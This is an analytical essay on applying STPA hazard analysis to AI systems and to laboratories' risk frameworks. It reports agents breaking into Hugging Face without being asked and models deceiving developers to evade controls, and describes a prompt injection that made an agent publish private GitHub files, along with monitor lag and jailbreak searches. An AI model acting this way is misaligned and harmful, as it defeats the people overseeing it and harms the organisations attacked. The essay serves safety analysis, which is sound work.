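In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied the coding agents that an AI company uses internally. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Of their six losses, the most relevant here are loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

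They identify eight hazards. For example, an agent may have more permissions than its task requires, or it may work faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The hazard they examine most closely is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They invert this hazard to get a constraint, that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If this constraint is violated, a second one applies, that the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

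The word "actual" makes this constraint hard to meet. A company knows what a model did in tests, but the model may be able to do more, and staff may later give it longer tasks or wider access. Checking the safeguards only once, before release, would therefore not be enough.

One way to violate the constraint is to shut down an agent only after it has done damage. This can happen if the alert arrives late or the company takes too long to approve the shutdown. According to the public descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues used, people review a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, which may be too late to prevent the damage.

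They also used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble. They found that a company could create a mismatch overnight by switching to a new model while its monitors were still tuned to the old one. A mismatch could also develop slowly, as staff grant exceptions, turn off alerts that rarely find anything, and review more code in the same amount of time.

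### What kind of evidence this is

Most of this research shows that trained people can use STPA to identify plausible hazards in AI systems. None of these studies shows that an analysis prevented a real loss, and none had separate teams apply different methods to the same system, as the fertilizer plant test did. Mylius applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent that might leak its developer's code. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, but his evidence is his own analysis of a published scenario, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The December 2025 paper also doesn't compare its method with others.

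Several of the analyses rely on public documents. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and that only developers have the data to check. They also discarded two of their FRAM results, one because it was unrealistic given the company's basic safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

A small group of people wrote much of this literature. Joshua Kroll co-wrote both the prescription study and *Unsafe at any AUC*, Yining Hong and Christian Kästner worked on both the trail and calendar assistants, and Sean Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control papers. The method has therefore had fewer independent tests than there are papers.

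The break-in at Hugging Face began the month after Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis, and it closely fits their hazard of agents outpacing oversight. So the hazard is real, but broad enough to fit many incidents.

Mylius proposes a pilot that could provide better evidence. One or two people would analyse a single threat at an AI company, record how long it took, and compare their scenarios with the risks the company had already identified. The test would be stronger if the company finalised both lists before release and later checked which incidents appeared on each.

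### Labour, judgement and help from language models

AI companies may object that STPA takes too much time and requires experts they don't have. Mylius replies that a company can start with the most serious losses, reuse much of an analysis for later products, and compare the cost of the analysis with the cost of the harm it might prevent. He expects that someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. His reply is reasonable for a company with safety engineers, but less so for a small team building an app.

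A hazard analysis is also limited by what the experts doing it know. Jatho and colleagues believe that STPA depends more on the people in the team than conventional safety analysis does, and they say having a sociologist helped a great deal. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would identify different hazards, but they reply that STPA makes each judgement visible, so others can challenge it. Mylius adds that numerical methods may do no better when there is little data and the worst outcomes have never happened.

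Language models now do some of the work cheaply. GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, helped Hong and colleagues get from losses to hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. Carlucci and colleagues had one model suggest loss scenarios and another group them. Mylius points out that STPA suits this division of labour because it consists of small, well-defined tasks whose results people can trace and check.

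Checking the trail assistant's original 1,159 hazards at one minute each would still take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues also warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may produce a superficial analysis.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes other errors. A model may cite a safety standard that is irrelevant or doesn't exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". A poorly designed tool may also fail to record which model and prompt produced a result.

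They applied STPA to tools of this kind and used the results to design their own tool. Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool automatically checks for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If it finds an error, engineers can still read the analysis but must give a written reason before exporting it as a PDF or emailing it.

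In a small test with adversarial prompts, the tool's rules for writing analyses raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. Stronger models also helped. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of the rules for running it safely, and a weaker pair recovered three. But a program counted these rules by searching for certain wording, so the result is weak evidence of whether the analysis was sound. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier, more impressive result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions.

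Language models reduce the labour of drafting a hazard analysis, but it is less clear how much they reduce the total work. A laboratory that uses its own model also risks creating one of the hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list, in which the system under evaluation influences its own evaluation. Carlucci and colleagues used language models themselves and warn that doing so can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

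### Missing losses, open-ended models and hostile users

STPA can trace a hazard only to losses that the analysts have listed. In the storyboard case, Rismani and colleagues include the hazard that a video spreads false and harmful information, but they link it only to loss of quality and reputation, because harm to the people it deceives is not on their list. The chat-monitoring example starts with one loss, the explosion. Harm to people affected by false alarms appears only later, in one scenario, and loss of privacy for the people under surveillance is not listed.

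Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing losses from existing catalogues of AI harms, industry regulations and consultation with affected communities. Analysts can revise the list as they go. Hong and colleagues tried to include indirect stakeholders from the start, but found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like bureaucratic paperwork.

A general-purpose model has no fixed use from which analysts can derive losses. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for anything broader. Limiting the analysis to the model itself doesn't solve the problem either. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose a model's data and architecture but don't control, or always understand, what it learns.

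One option is to limit a hazard analysis to a particular deployment. A coding agent can do many things, but within a company it has certain permissions and people who review its work. This approach works less well for a public chatbot, where almost any answer could help cause a loss in the worst case. Its developer could analyse the most common and dangerous uses one by one, but would miss those that nobody expected.

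Hostile users make hazard analysis harder because they adapt to safeguards. The December 2025 paper leaves out malicious people, and FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent trying to evade its monitors. STPA's worst-case approach helps somewhat, since analysts don't need to predict an attacker's exact words. Doshi and colleagues cite an attack in which hidden instructions made an agent read private files on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and publish them. A rule that private data must never reach a public page would block this however the attacker worded the instructions, but it would cover only the routes that developers know about.

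### Opaque controllers and the missing score

STPA explains unsafe control actions partly by the controller's decision rules and its understanding of the situation. Engineers can ask a pilot about both and read a braking system's code, but they can't read a neural network in the same way. The December 2025 paper argues that people's reasoning is also hard to inspect, and that STPA has long been used to analyze systems with human controllers. It acknowledges that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale at which it can deceive.

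*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses tests when analysts can't inspect the controller's reasoning. Its example is a simulated drone trained by reinforcement learning to deliver packages in a forest. The paper lists four losses: injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The hazards are that the drone gets within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, doesn't reach its destination, or can't recover from an extreme manoeuvre.

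Senczyszyn and colleagues divide a drone's flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method tests each phase under worsening conditions, such as noisy sensors, a partly blocked view and winds of up to 40 mph. If the drone lands dangerously in strong wind, engineers can forbid it to fly in such wind, or retrain it with more wind and a penalty for hard landings, and then repeat the tests. The researchers say this cannot guarantee safety. Testing the phases separately could also miss problems between them, such as the drone starting its descent off balance after swerving around a tree.

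The penalty for hard landings is a partial answer to another objection, that STPA gives developers no score for training or comparing models. If a hazard is well defined, developers can measure how often it occurs. They could compare two drones by how often each gets within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, or two calendar agents by how often each tries to send private details to the wrong person. The number of hazards in an analysis would not work as a score. Analysts found 21 for facial recognition in criminal justice and 1,159 for the trail assistant before merging them, but the difference reflects how finely they divided the hazards rather than how dangerous the systems are.

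## Losses and thresholds in laboratories' risk frameworks

AI laboratories define safety by more than their models' outputs. The largest ones also publish risk frameworks, policies for preventing the worst harm their models could contribute to. Like STPA, these frameworks start with outcomes that people find unacceptable.

### Where the lines are

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy on the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets Californian and European rules. Anthropic's equivalent is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

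Two US states also have laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. California's is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definitions come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

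| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths from a single incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic's policy | No number | No number |
| Google's framework | No number | No number |
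| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident |

Deaths, injuries and destroyed property are losses in the engineering sense. The definition in the Preparedness Framework also names no component or cause, as Leveson and Thomas advise, so it would cover thousands of deaths from a pandemic, a blackout or an unforeseen cause.

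The state laws also require the loss to have one of three causes. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a model running a waterworks misread a sensor and added far too much chlorine, killing 60 people, the deaths would probably not count, because an accident isn't murder and the model didn't evade anyone's control.

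Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It is more specific about scale for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, where its concern is events at least as bad as Covid-19. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from lesser "significant" harm but doesn't quantify either, so outsiders can't tell exactly which disasters would count.

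The thresholds are value judgements. An earlier draft of SB 53 set California's at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators later lowered it to 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI chose the much higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

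Many losses fall below all these thresholds. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and a voter who misses a deadline suffers no physical harm. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice in separate conversations and 5,000 people died as a result, no single incident would come close to 50 deaths. The Preparedness Framework's definition doesn't require a single incident, but OpenAI limits which dangers it tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

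A laboratory can drop a loss from its risk framework and later restore it. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The Frontier Governance Framework included it again a year later, probably because of the European rules, since California's definition doesn't mention it.

OpenAI says it also works on many harms below its threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention. For less severe harms, Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Each company therefore uses both definitions of safety. Its staff trace how a model could contribute to the largest losses, and for many smaller ones they rely mainly on a content policy and a score.

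### A capability is not a hazard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most company policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require stronger safeguards. Companies use these thresholds because they can't wait for thousands of deaths before acting. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model can give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

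An analyst can test this threshold against Leveson and Thomas's three criteria for a hazard. The ability it describes could lead to a loss, because in the worst case someone makes the weapon and uses it. Whether the ability is a state of the system depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, since it belongs to the model, which is only one component of a product like ChatGPT.

"High" capability fails the third criterion, that a hazard is something to prevent. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and released them with extra safeguards. It expects broad access to help people who defend computer systems, because the models are better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. The capability resembles "aircraft in flight" because a model must be able to find weaknesses to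 help people fix them.

Flying at 35,000 feet isn't a hazard either, but flying there without cabin pressure or oxygen is. For the biological threshold, the hazard might be:

H-1: The service gives people it has not checked the help they would need to make a biological weapon [L-1]

L-1 is death or serious injury. The service includes the model, its safeguards, the account rules and the staff. The developer can prevent H-1 without removing all biological information from the model. A shorter version of H-1, "a dangerous capability is available without adequate safeguards", has the right structure but doesn't specify what "adequate" means. Google's definition already accounts for safeguards, because its critical thresholds mark where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Carlucci and colleagues express the same idea in their constraint that safeguards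 must match a model's actual capabilities.

A threshold is still useful as part of a control loop. The company is the controller, tests of the model's abilities are its feedback, and its control actions include adding safeguards and cancelling a release. This loop fails if the tests underestimate those abilities. OpenAI therefore treats a single measurement of ability as a lower bound, and has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. Google sets alerts slightly below its critical thresholds. These precautions resemble STPA's worst-case assumption.

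The loop can also fail because nobody set a threshold for the relevant danger. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the thresholds, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. But Google derives its critical thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so a model could stay below all of them and still contribute to a disaster by another path.

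Some thresholds depend on how a model is used as well as on its abilities. One of Anthropic's applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with disastrous consequences. A company could cross this threshold without changing its model, by giving the model access to more of the company's computers. Such a threshold is closer to a hazardous system state than one based only on abilities, but companies may want agents with this access. The state to prevent is one in which an agent can carry out serious sabotage without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

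SB 53 also comes close to naming a hazard. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has suffered a loss. The requirement applies only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Companies still have to decide how much risk to accept once safeguards are in place. Google may consider that releasing its model would add little risk if another public model is equally capable and less well protected. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, withholding it may not save anyone. A safety engineer might still object that a chemical plant's toxic release is a hazard even if the plant next door is leaking too.

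Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

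### An attacker's chain of steps

An attacker needs more than one harmful reply from a model to cause mass deaths. OpenAI states in its card for GPT-5.6 that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps". A cyberattacker, for example, might have to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, break in undetected, and do the damage. In tests, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, could find weaknesses and parts of exploits, but they couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

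OpenAI puts safeguards along the chain of steps leading to severe harm, so that an attacker who completes one step still can't cause that harm. It trains the models to behave safely. For Sol and Terra, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity can interrupt answers on sensitive subjects. Other systems scan certain conversations or look for patterns across several. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive abilities for defenders it trusts. To find gaps in these safeguards, it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, using over 700,000 hours of chip time.

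If safeguards fail independently, the chances of getting past each one multiply. Suppose there are four, and each misses one attempt in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But if the same jailbreak got past three of the safeguards at once in one out of ten attempts, the success rate would be one in 100. Attackers can also keep trying, and even at one in 10,000, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It therefore matters whether the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

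Leveson developed STAMP partly because chains of events are a poor model of many accidents. For example, barriers can interfere with one another, as they did at Moerdijk. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they also inconvenience innocent users, so OpenAI lets people easily retry their prompts on less capable models. An STPA team would ask whether the safeguards on those models are strong enough for the requests that Sol blocks.

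Another problem is that severe harm may occur without a malicious customer. OpenAI published the card on July 9, the day after its agents set up the message board they used in the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so safeguards against malicious customers would not have been enough to prevent the break-in.

A chain of events is a better model of a deliberate attack than of an accident. An analyst has to choose where an accident's chain begins, whereas an attacker has a goal and needs to complete certain steps to reach it. Defenders can defeat the attack by blocking any step that every route requires. Blocking other steps may only delay it, but the delay gives defenders time to notice.

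This reasoning also explains some capability thresholds. Google defines its critical thresholds by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could replace the specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to new biological and chemical weapons. Once a model crosses that threshold, the scarcity no longer protects people, and the company has to put another obstacle in place.

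Analysts can use the chain to write loss scenarios about attackers, and the control structure to check whether each safeguard and the staff behind it have the information and authority to stop the next step.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

When a model reaches a critical threshold, Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic similarly calls for a "strong argument" at each threshold.

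*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, criticizes how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. Its main objection is that their safety cases tend to address whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers develop the safety case from the start of a project until the system is retired. They consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and a crash-free test flight is only part of the evidence.

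According to the critique, researchers also identify hazards inconsistently. Some count only harm above a certain size, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The critique gives the example of a developer who gives a model a badly specified goal. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. STPA makes the question easier to answer because it separates identifying causes from ranking losses. The bad goal is a possible cause of a hazard however small the damage, and stakeholders can rank the losses it might lead to.

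Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who wrote the critique, recommend that developers first describe the system and its context and define its hazards clearly, then remove the hazards they can and make the others less likely or less severe. They also recommend keeping a hazard log, which records each hazard and who must deal with it, and documenting who accepts the remaining risk.

One of their examples is weapons knowledge, which comes partly from training data too extensive for a developer to clean completely. The developer could use human feedback to train the model not to share the knowledge, and then train it to reason about safety rules before answering. Human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, so somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk.

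They also sketch a safety case whose top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazardous events, each with evidence from development, release and later use. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The other is "CBRN capabilities", meaning abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leveson would not call these capabilities a hazard, for the same reason that a capability threshold isn't one. H-1 would be a better starting point, because the developer could then argue that the service prevents it.

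Part of the critique applies less to the current frameworks than to the older versions it cites. Google now assesses risk throughout development, and its framework covers risky internal uses of models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that includes some models it uses only internally. But Google still requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical threshold, so the formal argument may come after many important design decisions.

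Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, raises a different objection. He argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. That fairly describes good practice, but people who have to argue that a product is safe may still be tempted to stop looking for problems. In its policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising significant effort to investigate the case that its models are dangerous.

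### From a hazard to an output test

Laboratories already base some tests on threats. Google's "early warning evaluations" test the scenarios its analysts have identified, but they measure what a model can do rather than whether a hazard occurs. OpenAI's jailbreak test comes closer to measuring hazards. Simulated attackers adapt their approach during a conversation, and graders judge whether the model's replies would meaningfully help them do harm. But the test covers only one layer of protection, because OpenAI runs it without the full set of production safeguards.

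A company could derive a test of the whole service from a hazard. The following example is invented:

| Entry | Content | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | People die or suffer serious injury | Stakeholders |
| Hazard H-2 | The service provides a working attack on a hospital's computers to someone whose authority to test them it has not checked | L-1 |
| Unsafe control action UCA-1 | The model supplies the last missing part of the attack when nobody has checked the customer's authority | H-2 |
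| Loss scenario S-1 | An attacker requests each part from a different account, and no safeguard connects the requests | UCA-1 |
| Requirement R-1 | The service must connect related requests and stop helping before the customer has a working attack | S-1 |
| Test T-1 | Testers with several accounts try to assemble an attack on a copy of a hospital's system, with all production safeguards on | R-1 |

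The testers would run whatever they had assembled against the copy and count the successful attempts. If 6 of 200 attempts succeeded, the failure rate would be 3%, even if a grader who read each reply separately found nothing wrong. The company could also use the records to check whether monitoring had missed the connection or detected it too late.

A service that refused all security questions would pass T-1, so the company would need a second test for the opposite hazard, in which a hospital under attack can't get help. In that test, a verified security team would ask the service to analyse real attack code, as Hugging Face's team tried to do in July.

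If none of 200 attempts succeeded, the true success rate for similar attempts could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level, and more skilled attackers might do better than the testers. For a loss this serious, the company would probably want to run many more attempts and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's requests, such as giving hospitals time to fix a weakness before the model becomes widely available.
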